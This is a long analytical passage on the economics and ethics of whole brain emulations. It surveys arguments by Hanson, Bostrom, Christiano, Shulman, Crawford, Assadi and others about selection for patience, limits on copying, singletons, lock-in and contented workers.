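Bostrom's outsourcing scenario depends on whether the brain has parts that engineers could swap. Participants in an exchange on the Extropy mailing list, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, disagreed about this. Some argued that the brain follows a small number of principles, which scientists could learn and use to redesign it. Others compared it to old software, which programmers usually have limited success in reorganising. Nobody knows whether brains are more modular than ordinary programs, or whether their parts all use the same "language". If two people's brains represent contract law in different ways, Farah could not simply plug in someone else's module. Researchers could test this by joining matching parts of two emulated animals and seeing whether the animals still behaved normally.

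Whether Alexander's tweaks would work depends partly on whether ability can be separated from inclination. If a lawyer notices a dangerous clause with the same brain processes that make her daydream about philosophy, a tweak that stopped the daydreams would make her worse at her job. If the processes are separate, an employer could remove the daydreams and keep the skill. Some people live fairly normal lives after surgeons remove half of the cerebrum, which shows that large changes to a brain need not be fatal, but to make a profit an employer would need changes that improved a mind already among the best in the world.

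Employers could answer many of these questions by trial and error, including which moods suit which jobs. For example, they could run a thousand slightly different copies of a lawyer and compare how well they draft contracts. These trials wouldn't show whether an altered copy was still conscious, because she might say she enjoyed her work whether or not she felt anything. To find out, someone would need to know which brain processes produce experience and check that the change had left them intact.

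## Christiano's forecast: selection for patience, and room for altruism

Bostrom and Alexander fear that competition would eliminate everything that doesn't help an emulation compete. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks a desire to do good could survive, because people who have it can compete as hard as anyone else. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), he argues that long-run selection favours patience, in selfish and generous people alike. His median expectation was a future much more altruistic than the present.

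Christiano's argument is a general one about the far future, and he doesn't discuss emulations. He has in mind any people, organisations or machines that can plan ahead and pass on their values. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi traces the argument to a 2012 post by Shulman, written two years after Shulman's paper on superorganisms.

### Why an altruist would compete

Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people, and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she spends all she has on making people happy now, he will take the rest of the universe. Christiano argues that she can foresee this, so she will gather resources as eagerly as he does, or join with others to stop him, and do most of her good later. If both plan this way, selection should not favour either.

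Selection favours people who care about the future over those who care little about it. Patient investors earn higher returns and end up owning more. People who care about the next century may have more children, or put their political effort into lasting institutions rather than this year's vote.

Christiano offers two explanations for why history doesn't look much like this. One is that animals, including humans, seldom reason backwards from a distant goal. People who want to help others mostly help them now, so power goes to the people who seek it. The other is that people can't pass on their values reliably. Children form their own opinions, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff from the general population, whose values gradually replace the founder's.

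Emulation would largely solve the copying problem, since a copy starts with all of the original's values, but it wouldn't make people plan further ahead than they did before the scan. The argument therefore applies to emulations only if some of the people scanned are unusually good at sticking to long-term goals. Lenders looking for reliable borrowers might well pick such people.

### Two lineages of lawyers

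Leo and Maya are equally good contract lawyers. Leo wants his copies to be as rich and numerous as possible, while Maya wants to pay, one day, for a vast sanctuary where animals never suffer. Each starts with one machine, reinvests everything and doubles in wealth every month. After two years each lineage owns about 16.8 million machines, and nobody could tell from their accounts that Maya is the altruist.

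Maya then starts spending a tenth of her income on the sanctuary, and falls behind as the lineage that spent a tenth of its income on music did. Her share of the wealth she and Leo own drops from 50 per cent to 30 per cent after one year, 16 per cent after two and 1.5 per cent after five. She is still getting richer, and the sanctuary is still growing. But she may lose her wealth if Leo can use his to take it or to outvote her.

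Waiting was still the right choice by her own standards. If she had spent a tenth of her income from the first day, after two years her remaining wealth plus all her spending would have been worth about 3.5 million machines, roughly a fifth of what she actually had.

Unlike Maya, though, Leo never has to stop competing to get what he wants, because he wants more copies of himself, and making them is how his lineage grows. If he wanted his copies to enjoy concerts, he would be in Maya's position and would have to put off the concerts while he competed.

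So Maya needs a time when she can spend without losing everything to Leo. Assadi thinks this would require defence to be much easier than attack. He compares it to the position of hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands, who could ignore the spread of farming until farmers had ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe might isolate groups of galaxies in the same way. Emulations would need something sooner, such as an enforceable treaty or a legal system that protected property. An end to economic growth would leave Leo with nothing productive to invest in, but this would help Maya only if he couldn't invest in weapons instead.

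### How much patience emulations would need

If savings double every month, an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a human experiences about 83 years per doubling, so her savings grow by only about 0.8 per cent per subjective year. Anyone who discounts future pleasures more steeply than that would tend to run her savings down. Rogers estimates that people should value a benefit a generation away about half as much as one today, which implies a discount of between 2 and 3 per cent a year. If people really discount the future that steeply, most of them would run down their savings as emulations.

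An emulation who lives on investments could avoid waiting for them to grow by having herself switched off for a month and waking up twice as rich. A worker can't do this, because she earns nothing while she is off. Selection for patience would therefore be strongest among those who have to work.

It is less clear that patience would favour altruists. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, points out that an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to care about the distant future as any altruist. Christiano allows for something like this. He predicts that preferences about "what happens to me" will decline, but adds that he means a narrow idea of personal identity. A copy who cares only about herself and will end in an hour has nothing to save for. But Hanson and Shulman expect successful emulations to think of the whole clan as themselves, and a copy who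 does so can be selfish and endlessly patient, as Leo is.

Tomasik expects altruism to survive, but as a minority value. He thinks much of today's kindness comes from emotions that are by-products of our evolution, and that competition could eliminate these emotions. Powerful agents would still return one another's favours, because doing so benefits them, but it is uncertain whether they would care about animals or others who can offer nothing in return. He also warns that it is easy to devise convincing theoretical arguments for opposite conclusions. As a starting guess, he expects the mix of selfish and altruistic forces to resemble that among powerful people now.

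Christiano thinks altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they held only 1 per cent of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create large numbers of new people or to make sure that new minds enjoy their lives.

### The reply from the Center on Long-Term Risk

The most detailed criticism is Crawford's *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with extreme suffering in the future. Crawford disputes all three premises he identifies in Christiano's argument: that people who care most about the far future will have an outsized influence on it, that their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's, and that a future shaped by people with good values will be good.

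Christiano's evidence about values is that people seem generous and fair-minded when they talk about the distant future. He guesses that a mixture of everyone's long-term aims would be worse than his own by perhaps a factor of 10, and probably not by a factor of 1,000. He admits that he is thinking mostly of academics and intellectuals. Crawford replies that Nazis, Maoists and religious fundamentalists also care a great deal about the future. To see what happens when such people compete with patient altruists, he uses a standard equation from evolutionary game theory:

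change in a group's share = its share × (its growth rate − the average growth rate)

In a world without fanatics, altruists do well. If they start as 1 per cent of the population and grow 50 per cent faster than everyone else each year, they make up 10 per cent after five years and 60 per cent after ten. (Crawford also says that a 10 per cent advantage would take them to 5 per cent within seven years, but his equation gives about 16.)

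He then adds fanatics, who start at 0.2 per cent and grow a fifth faster than the altruists. The altruists' share rises to just over 20 per cent after about eight years, then falls to about 5 per cent by year 15, when the fanatics have nearly all the rest. Both groups are patient, and the altruists lose only because they spread more slowly.

Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead forever. In another example, ten fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2 while the other nine grow at 0.8, and the altruists grow steadily at 1.5. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but each averages only 0.92 over a full cycle, so the altruists win. Fanaticism that rises in a crisis and then fades is therefore less dangerous than fanaticism that lasts. This is a concern with emulations, because a clan could save a fanatic when he is most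 devoted and start every new copy from that file.

Emulation also makes evidence about ordinary people's values less relevant, because one patient fanatic among the founders of the largest clans could matter more than millions of generous people who were never scanned.

Crawford objects to the premise about influence, arguing that careful altruists may hesitate to take drastic steps because they know how much is at stake, how little they can predict, and that they might later change their minds about what is good. People with short-term aims may take such steps without thinking about the consequences. For example, a company that fills every office with copies of one obedient lawyer to improve this quarter's profits could shape values for centuries.

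This shows that someone impatient could end the competition early, though it doesn't refute the claim that patience grows over many rounds. Christiano made a similar point when a reader asked whether minds with stable values could keep up with less orderly ones. He thought a competitor that could not reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won an irreversible victory, for example by killing everyone else. The reader answered that the stable minds people could build in time might be too inefficient. Shulman's superorganisms would have the same problem if they refused mind tweaks that might alter their aims.

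Crawford thinks the result might not be good even if patient altruists did win. They might fail to give powerful AI systems their values, or succeed and later regret the values they chose. He thinks the future could go badly in many ways and well in few. He concludes that we should be deeply uncertain about the future, which is a weaker claim than that it will be bad.

### Whether minds would come to want descendants

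Christiano's argument depends on Maya continuing to care about the sanctuary for as long as she waits. Hanson doubts that such aims would last. In *On Evolved Values*, a post from December 2021, he predicts that after enough further evolution our descendants will know that they "simply value more descendants". Humans now have a jumble of desires that led our ancestors to have children in the places where they lived. He argues that a mind that knew directly what it was trying to achieve would make better decisions in a changing world. He thinks this applies to artificial minds as well as biological ones, and under any government. If officials decided who could reproduce, for example, selection would favour people who were good at winning officials over.

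Hanson grants that people can choose not to compete, but argues that people like them will then make up a shrinking share of the future. For example, an inventor who neglects her own lineage to help everyone makes such inventors rarer. The only way he sees to avoid this is a government strong enough to stop evolution, and he fears that civilisation would slowly rot under it.

Christiano and Hanson agree about how successful minds would behave, but disagree about whether an aim beyond growth is a handicap. The handicap might be small. Suppose Maya's and Leo's lineages start with equal wealth, and every month 1 per cent of Maya's goes to impatient copies who spend it on animals. Her lineage would have 44 per cent of their combined wealth after two years, but only 23 per cent after ten. Her aim could easily survive the year or two that Hanson expects the emulation era to last, but not a competition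 that went on indefinitely.

Readers of Hanson's post questioned whether selection would favour wanting descendants. One imagined two groups of equal size. The first cares about descendants 10 out of 10 but is bad at having them, and the second cares only 4 out of 10 but is very effective. If the second grew to 95 per cent of the population, average concern for descendants would fall from 7 to 4.3. Another reader pointed out that minds made by somebody else need not want to reproduce at all. This applies to employed emulations, because their employers decide whether to copy them. An emulation who only wants to draft contracts could become the most copied person in history without wanting any copies.

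Hanson later changed his mind somewhat. In *More On Evolved Values*, he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. An evolved mind might unconsciously want only long-term influence, while consciously and sincerely professing various ideals to show which allies it stood with. Different groups would hold different things sacred, much as they do now. Hanson adds that the gap between professed values and conduct has to be smaller when others can watch closely. Clients who had hired thousands of Leo's copies would know his habits well, but if he said he was saving for an animal sanctuary, they might have to wait until the competition ended to find out whether he meant it.

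### What counts as success when minds are copied

"More descendants" is an ambiguous aim for emulations. Suppose one lineage runs 24 copies a day on a single machine, each for an hour, and saves nothing. After a year it has made 8,760 copies and still has one machine. Another lineage runs only long-lived copies and doubles its machines every month, so it ends the year with 4,096 machines, each running one copy. The first lineage has had more than twice as many descendants, but the second can now make thousands of times as many.

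A better measure of a lineage's success is its share of the resources that will fund future copies. Those resources are the emulations' own wealth if they own themselves, and otherwise whatever their owners will spend on running them.

A lineage can also grow rich while losing its original values. Suppose that in each subjective century, a tenth of the copies of Maya who still care about the sanctuary lose interest but keep saving out of habit. After two calendar years, or 2,000 subjective years, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, would still want to build it. By then her clan might own half the world without using any of it for what she wanted.

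### Aims that can wait

Christiano's argument shows that competition can force people with very different final aims to behave alike for a time, without making them want the same things. This answers the claim that only selfish people could win. But it applies only to aims that lose little by being postponed, which include cruel aims as well as building a sanctuary, creating happy people or covering a planet with cathedrals.

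Many ordinary values are about the present. Maya can't put off comforting a friend who is grieving now, or helping an animal that will die before the sanctuary opens. She can postpone play and leisure, but the copies who work and end in the meantime will never have any. Moral rules are even harder to postpone, because someone who believes that lying is wrong would violate that belief by lying for a thousand years, even if they were honest afterwards. A clan that planned to abolish the deletion of copies once it had won might have to delete as many as its rivals did until then, and nobody who thought each deletion was a murder could take part.

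## Proposals to control which emulations are copied

Maya, who must compete for years before she can build her animal sanctuary, would be better off if the law had limited copying from the start. All the forecasts assume there is no such limit. In Hanson's forecast, wages fall because somebody can always make another lawyer. In Caplan's, owners can fill a trade with obedient workers because emulations have no legal right to refuse. In Shulman's, groups can delete as many copies as they like.

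Suppose instead that each person could have at most 1,000 copies, however much they earned. Once Farah's clan reached the limit, her willingness to live on 12 a day would not gain it any more copies. If clients wanted a million lawyers, they would have to hire copies of at least 1,000 different people. Low pay and mind tweaks could still change those people, but no single clan could replace all the others.

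A limit on the total number of emulations would do much less. If the law allowed only a million machines, their owners would still rent them to whoever paid most. A guaranteed income would not be enough either. Bostrom points out that a government would soon go bankrupt if it promised every emulation a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely. If emulations doubled every week and the economy doubled every four weeks, after four weeks the government would have twice the tax revenue and 16 times as many claimants.

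### Keeping unwanted minds from appearing

Bostrom considers two ways to prevent a future of workers without leisure or consciousness. A society could stop such workers from appearing, or it could make sure they had no competitive advantage. He rejects the idea that the fittest minds deserve to inherit the world. A plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that outcome good.

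Copying errors would be easy to prevent, because a company could check each copy against the original before running it. But emulations would also change as they aged, learned and picked up new ideas, and combining modules from different minds could have unforeseen effects. To prevent all of this, a society might have to ban experiments and never reorganise itself. Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

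He suggests a milder safeguard for emulations who want to stay as they are. Before changing her mind's software, an emulation could appoint a copy of herself as overseer, with the power to reverse the change if it turned out badly. Maya might use an overseer to make sure that she still wanted to build the sanctuary after an upgrade. But an overseer would not restrain Leo, who wants only to be rich and to have many copies of himself.

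Bostrom thinks prevention would fail mainly because some people alive today would happily give up leisure, or hand over their thinking to outside services, if it let them make more copies of themselves. Their copies would eventually dominate even if nobody else changed. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population. Refusing to scan them would be less drastic, but it would require a reliable test to identify them and the cooperation of every scanning company in the world.

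### Changing what pays

Bostrom's other option is to change which traits are profitable. A ban on rented modules would be simple but wasteful, because he assumes renting is often the most efficient way to get work done. He prefers to tax rented modules and subsidise people who keep whole minds. Farah gained 0.4 a day by renting an arithmetic module, so a tax of 0.5 would make it cheaper for her to do her own sums. An engineer who saved 3 a day with the same module would pay the tax and keep renting.

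This may sound like helping the weak at the expense of the strong, but Bostrom replies that social arrangements partly determine who is strong. For example, a talented investor does well only where the law protects property.

People who value play and conscious experience could also pay for them without government help. Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that a free market would protect these eudaemonic agents. One is that property rights may fail. Competitors who had become immensely powerful could take the eudaemonic agents' property openly, or persuade governments to pass laws that take it. Even if property rights were perfectly enforced, more efficient competitors could still claim most of space first.

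Another reason is that the eudaemonic agents might gradually lose their taste for leisure. His remaining reason is that the survival of such minds is a public good, which people can enjoy without paying for it. Suppose a million emulations each think it worth 5 a year to know that somebody still plays music for its own sake, and supporting the musicians costs a million a year. If everyone paid 1, everyone would be better off by 4. But one person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each keeps her money and the musicians disappear. Large clans might partly solve this problem. A clan with 300,000 members would value the music at 1.5 million a year in total, so if its members could decide together, they would gain by paying the full million themselves.

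### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

A single country could adopt Bostrom's taxes, but it would have to compete with countries that had not. Suppose two countries start equal. Lawyers in the first keep their own arithmetic modules and have 2 a day left over for new copies, while lawyers in the second rent modules and have 2.4. If growth is proportional to what is left over, and the first country doubles every month, the second will be about 28 times as large as the first after two years. The first country might give up its policy long before then, because its leaders could foresee it falling behind.

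Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could steer evolution for long, because it would have no rivals to punish it for accepting lower output. A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere accepted and enforced. It might interfere very little with daily life, and it could allow experiments as long as it could still intervene if one went wrong.

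Bostrom admits that eudaemonic agents might survive without a singleton. In a war over resources, they and their competitors would probably not form opposing sides. If emulations could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side early, on terms that protected them forever. But the victorious alliance would be a kind of singleton, and Bostrom would rather create one without the war.

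### Choosing the first emulations

Shulman agrees that emulations would have good reason to form a singleton, but he worries that by the time they did, competition might already have given them values that humanity would find alien. He therefore suggests shaping the earliest emulations to be benevolent, through careful selection, testing and cultivation. These emulations could then form the superorganisms that go on to create a singleton.

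Bostrom's taxes have to hold back the competition's winners indefinitely. Shulman's plan instead relies on good people winning, so the developers would need a lead over their rivals. If they spent six months on tests while a rival's population of emulations doubled every month, that population would have grown 64-fold before they started copying. Thorough tests would take less time if the emulations ran fast. At a thousand times human speed, a month of tests would cover about 83 years of a candidate's life. Human testers could watch only a tiny part of that, so they would need help from other emulations or from software.

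Cultivation also raises the question of who decides what counts as benevolent. A company could sincerely try to make its first emulations kind and still pass its founders' politics on to most of the future population.

### Whether anyone could enforce limits on copying

Hanson doubts that limits on copying would last, for the same reasons he gave Hughes when arguing against a high minimum wage. Employers could cut their costs almost a hundredfold by cheating, and stopping them might require inspections in every country.

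A limit of 1,000 copies per person would be less tempting to break. The best person in the world at a task is about 1.1 standard deviations ahead of the average for the best 1,000. With Hanson's estimate of how much productivity varies:

output of the best 1,000 ÷ output of the single best = e^(−0.235 × 1.1) ≈ 0.77

A firm that secretly ran only copies of the best lawyer would get about 30 per cent more work from each machine and would have to train only one person. In a market with thin margins, that is a strong incentive to break the law, so the law would need real enforcement. But the gain is far smaller than the hundredfold saving in Hanson's example.

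McCluskey thinks global agreements work when people agree on the goal, can measure it, and catching cheats costs little compared with what cheating earns. The agreement to phase out CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, met these conditions. Emulations would be much harder to police, because inspectors would have to understand almost any software well enough not to be fooled by its owner. Early scanning equipment would be specialised and fairly easy to regulate, but he expects people will eventually be able to make it at home.

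He also argues that the law does not have to catch every offender. Governments punish drunk drivers instead of banning alcohol, and they accept that some people will still drive drunk. Similarly, the authorities might let 1 or 2 per cent of emulations break the rules and act only if the number grew.

How well this would work depends on how fast the offenders multiply. Suppose law-abiding emulations double every month, and offenders, who start at 1 per cent of the population, grow a tenth faster. Offenders would take about five and a half years to reach half the population, which gives the authorities plenty of time. If the law instead stopped law-abiding emulations from multiplying, and offenders doubled every month, they would reach half in under seven months. Tolerance therefore suits rules that offenders gain little by breaking, such as a small tax on rented modules. A strict cap on numbers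 would need much quicker enforcement.

Rival powers could check on each other with Shulman's joint inspection teams. These would run inside a program whose code anyone could read, and every member would have an independent way to alert the world to a violation. But readable code can still hide a flaw. Assadi describes the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which asked programmers to write software for checking whether an object was a nuclear weapon, and to hide a flaw in it that would survive inspection. With the winning entry, an object containing very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Rival governments would have to worry about similar tricks in the program that ran their inspectors.

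### Assadi's three ways to escape competition

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that "almost no one would have chosen". In the main historical example, farmers gradually displaced foragers because they could feed more people from the same land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Nobody chose this change for humanity. Competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election, does not count. An evolutionary future need not be bad, since the definition concerns only whether people would have chosen it.

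Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders that lets each group ignore its rivals. Any of these might be enough, but none guarantees success. For example, a world government could fail to use its power.

The example of cooperation without a government is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along by one spot each day, and enforced these rules themselves. They could presumably see easily when somebody was in the wrong spot, whereas an employer could hide thousands of illegal copies in an ordinary data centre. Assadi suggests other tools that might help, including reliable lie detectors, large deposits that countries would lose if they broke a treaty, and robots that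 rivals build together to enforce one.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, then:

chance of an evolutionary future ≥ chance of no world government × chance of no strong cooperation, given no world government × chance of no strong defence, given neither of the others

Assadi does not put numbers on these chances. If each were 70 per cent, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 34 per cent. To put it below 1 per cent while treating the conditions equally, someone would have to be almost 80 per cent sure that each condition would hold, even after learning that the earlier ones had failed. Assadi concludes that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake. The overall figure would be lower because human extinction or an AI takeover could happen first.

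For emulations, timing matters as much as these chances. Assadi notes that competition could change what people value before anyone could stop it, so a later world government would choose the future using values that competition had already shaped. If the emulation era lasted only a year or two, as Hanson expects, a treaty that took ten years to negotiate would come too late.

Assadi also doubts that we could do much about the problem. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to prevent an evolutionary future may not achieve much.

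### The danger of permanent tyranny

Anyone strong enough to control copying worldwide could also use that power to oppress everyone. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would increase this risk, and Shulman's uniform officials could make the oppression permanent. Assadi quotes an earlier essay in which Caplan argued that a global totalitarian state would have no freer or richer neighbours to make its leaders doubt their system. It could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi therefore suggests that cooperation among several powers may be a more promising goal than a world government.

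Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how new technology could make such control last. Most of the essay concerns designed AI, but in one example, Stalin is able to upload his mind in the 1950s. Copies of him could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and his death would not have brought in new leaders. The regime might have been less stable than this suggests, since Stalin was notoriously suspicious of his colleagues and each copy would have known how ambitious the others were. Copies of someone obedient, such as Greta, might serve a tyrant better.

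Forethought points out that a ruler who could choose the values of new minds could create a population that sincerely approved of the regime. Such a ruler might not need police. People might also make their own values permanent. A religious zealot could edit his mind so that no evidence would ever shake his faith, and a community could pressure its members to do the same. Someone whose edit included a wish to keep it would probably never undo it.

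A ruler could gain permanent control in stages. A government secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for 40 more. A Forethought essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be.

Some protection against bad values may have to be permanent. *AGI and lock-in* suggests institutions that resist all changes except those made through processes people endorse in advance, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses the term "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a very good future without deciding now what that future should be. He thinks it would probably allow many moral views to flourish and keep many options open. A limit on copies per person would fit this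 aim better than choosing a few benevolent founders, because it would preserve more disagreement.

### Laws that expire

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should end after a set time unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under temporary agreements, which made other countries more willing to join the United States in the project. Negotiations for a permanent agreement started after five years, and the agreement took effect four years later.

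Forethought thinks temporary rules are especially suitable for the rights of artificial minds, because nobody yet knows what those rights should be. It also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computing instead of a number of years. For emulations running at a thousand times human speed, a 20-year law would last 20,000 subjective years. A law that lasted 20 subjective years would expire in about a week, leaving biological humans little time to decide whether to renew it.

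Someone would also have to decide who could vote on renewal. If each emulation had a vote, a clan that secretly broke a limit on copying could use its extra members to repeal it. Giving each clan one vote would prevent this, but a clan of two would then have as much say as a clan of a thousand.

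## Whether the resulting values would be worse

Hanson thinks life without a limit on copying would be fairly good. He expects most emulations to be glad they exist, partly because productive people tend to be happier. He also points out that the people of every era would have shocked their ancestors. Some of his critics accept that the emulations might be content, but deny that this settles whether the change in values would be a loss.

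### Hanson's verdict

In *Choices*, the part of *The Age of Em* that evaluates the scenario, Hanson starts with how people usually judge a distant future. In a 2013 study, Paul Bain and colleagues asked people about possible societies in 2050. Respondents cared most about how honest, caring and friendly the residents would be. They cared a little about self-discipline, equality and respect for tradition, and hardly at all about wealth, pleasure, freedom or crime. Hanson thinks emulations would do well by this standard, and also by the utilitarian standard of how many creatures find their lives worth living.

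Hanson's claim about warmth is hard to reconcile with another part of his forecast. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* quotes Hanson as saying that farmer-like emulations would be less bothered by violence and domination towards foreigners, children, slaves and animals. An emulation could be kind to her team and indifferent to all of these groups. The people in Bain's study presumably had a broader kind of friendliness in mind.

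Caplan asked Hanson to score several futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), and published the answers on Econlib (2016). Hanson gave a 2 to humanity continuing without any AI until it died out naturally, and a 5 to reaching the emulation era. If biological humans went extinct a year later, the score would fall to 4.9. Caplan was appalled that extinction lowered the score so little. Hanson answered that a tenth of a point is a huge harm when the whole future is worth so much. But the 5 also reflects his belief that emulations would give civilisation a decent chance of continuing, so someone could agree with the score and still find the era grim.

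### Whether productive people are happier

Satisfied workers tend to be better workers. In 2001 the psychologist Timothy Judge and colleagues combined 312 samples and found a correlation of about 0.30 between job satisfaction and job performance. If that relationship held all the way up to the best 1,000 workers in the world, about 95 per cent of clans would come from people who like their work more than the average person does.

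Success also makes people satisfied, though. The best contract lawyer in the world is rich, well known in her profession and free to turn down dull clients. Her copies would have her temperament, but they would earn little more than it costs to run them, and each would be no better at the job than a million others. We don't know how much of her contentment they would keep.

Experiments suggest that mood also affects output directly. Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi reported in 2015 that people solved about 12 per cent more addition problems after being cheered up, for example by a comedy clip. In 2023 Clément Bellet and colleagues reported that staff in British Telecom's call centres made about 13 per cent more sales in weeks when they were happy than when they were unhappy.

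These results give employers a reason not to run miserable emulations, at least for jobs like selling by phone. They do not show that emulations would be happy working 12 hours a day on subsistence pay, because the people in these studies could go home after work and did not risk being killed for working slowly.

### What our ancestors' disapproval shows

Hanson asks readers who dislike the emulations to first look at the era from its residents' point of view, considering what emulations enjoy, what they take pride in and what they would criticise about us. He compares these readers to parents considering disowning a child. *Superintelligence 18* quotes him telling readers who still want to disown their descendants, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

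The comparison with our ancestors suggests that strange values need not be bad. Many medieval farmers would have hated our religious tolerance, and few of us think they would have been right. But the comparison cannot show that the next change will be good, because the people who approve of each change had their values shaped by it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes this point about moral progress in general. If Germany had won the Second World War, prevailing values might now be much more authoritarian, and people who grew up with them would probably call that progress.

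A reader of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 essay about emulation and AI, applied the same doubt to a single life. The reader guessed that about 70 per cent of our approval of how we have changed is a tautology, because we value what we now value, and that only about 10 per cent reflects changes our younger selves would have endorsed.

It may be fairer to ask whether the earlier people would have approved. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion noted that pharaohs would have envied our painless dentistry. People today would approve of some parts of an emulation's life, since nearly everyone would like to be free of hunger, pain and illness, but they would approve less of its leisure and pay. Hanson points out that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few centuries ago. Caplan, in his review for Econlib (2016), asks whether that would comfort a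 middle-class parent whose child was going to live that way.

Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, is infuriated by people who approve in advance of whatever values the future may hold. He thinks they imagine only values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls that readers of a science fiction story were angry with its author for even imagining an otherwise ordinary future in which rape was legal. He credits Hanson with describing a future that does offend present values. But he notes that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has plenty of food, low crime and full employment, yet most readers think something has gone badly wrong there.

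Alexander concedes that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to people who are happy working 18 hours a day because someone selected them for it. He objects anyway, saying that his values may be "provincial and arbitrary" but they are his, and he would make any sacrifice to defend them.

This gives Alexander a reason to resist, but it doesn't show that the emulations would be mistaken. A medieval bishop could have defended the burning of heretics in the same way, and emulations could use the same argument against us. If each side may simply defend its own values, the result will depend on who has more power, so biological humans would have to act before emulations outnumbered them. Alexander would have to say which of his values deserve protection, and why, to persuade anyone who doesn't already share them.

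### Contentment that selection guarantees

Philosophers have long worried about people who are content because they have stopped wanting what they cannot have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. He argues that we can't justify keeping the grapes from the fox by saying that he doesn't want them, because he stopped wanting them only when he couldn't get them. Elster does not object to people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics did, but the fox neither chose the change nor noticed it.

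In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They did not think of themselves as deprived until a government programme told them about their rights and health. Nussbaum therefore judges lives by what people are able to do and be. Her list of ten central capabilities includes play, close relationships and some control over one's surroundings.

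If low pay made emulations stop caring about travel and leisure, as Hanson expects, Elster's criticism would apply to them, because they would be like the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. It doesn't apply to Farah, the lawyer who accepts 12 a day, because she was already content with very little before she was scanned, when she could have had more.

It does apply to anyone who uses her contentment to defend the economy. Suppose a company dismisses everyone who complains about the canteen, then reports that all its staff like the food. The report is true, and the staff are not fooling themselves, but the company would have got the same result with almost any food that somebody liked. Similarly, a survey of emulations could show that the workers liked their lives, which matters a great deal to them, but not that the economy suited people in general.

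According to Oesterheld, emulations deciding whether to make a copy would think more than we do about whether a particular life is worth starting, because they could predict a copy's life much better than parents can predict a child's. The copy would also be less likely to resent her existence, since she would remember agreeing to it. But selection would strongly favour emulations who sincerely believe that a life without much leisure is worth living, and who therefore agree to be copied more readily than others would.

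Nussbaum would ask whether Farah could stop and play if she wanted to. A copy with some savings could do so for a while, but one whose employer would end her for stopping could not, even if she never wanted to stop.

### Choosing willing workers and making them

The philosopher Steve Petersen argues in *Designing People to Serve* (2012) that creating an artificial person who loves doing laundry need not wrong that person. He reasons that a life spent doing what one loves can be good, and that this person would not have existed with different desires. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). Their examples include a conscious probe designed to fly happily into the sun for science. They argue that a being with the moral status of a person should be able to appreciate its own worth and be free to explore other values,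 including some its makers would dislike.

Hugo loved drafting contracts long before anyone considered scanning him, so a company that copied him could say that it had not given him this desire. He developed it in a life that offered other careers, and he could agree to the copying. He would also keep his other attachments, which an engineer could leave out when building a mind from scratch to love drafting contracts.

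If the engineer built a mind exactly like Hugo's, the two would be equally happy. But the engineer, unlike the company, would have given another person a desire in order to profit from it. In practice the two minds would probably also differ, and Hugo would be better able to reconsider what he wants. Choosing people who already love their work therefore seems less objectionable than making people who love it.

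The difference shrinks if the company keeps selecting. Suppose it puts copies of Hugo through Shulman's repeated rounds of training, and each time keeps the copy who is least easily bored. The company has then shaped the final copy much as a designer would, even though nobody has written a desire into him. Hugo may have agreed only to the first copy.

Short-lived copies are a hard case even without such training. A lawyer who works gladly for an hour and then ends is rather like the probe flying into the sun. She gives up little if she is right that she survives in her other copies, but she has only an hour to reconsider if she is wrong.

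Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for digital minds. Our suspicion of happy servants may be one of them. The suspicion is usually sensible, because human servants who said they loved serving have often had little choice, but it may be misplaced with Hugo, who had plenty of choice.

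### Where moral standards disagree

For a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being, the value of a huge population depends on what stops pay from falling. In Extropy (1994), Hanson described a values limit, the lowest wage that any capable person would accept. If pay fell that far, a copy would judge her own life only just worth living. If it stopped earlier, at subsistence, people who would have been glad to live on even less could be very happy. Hanson has guessed that a typical emulation would have about 10 per cent more than subsistence.

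In this invented example, 0 means a life that is neither better nor worse than not existing.

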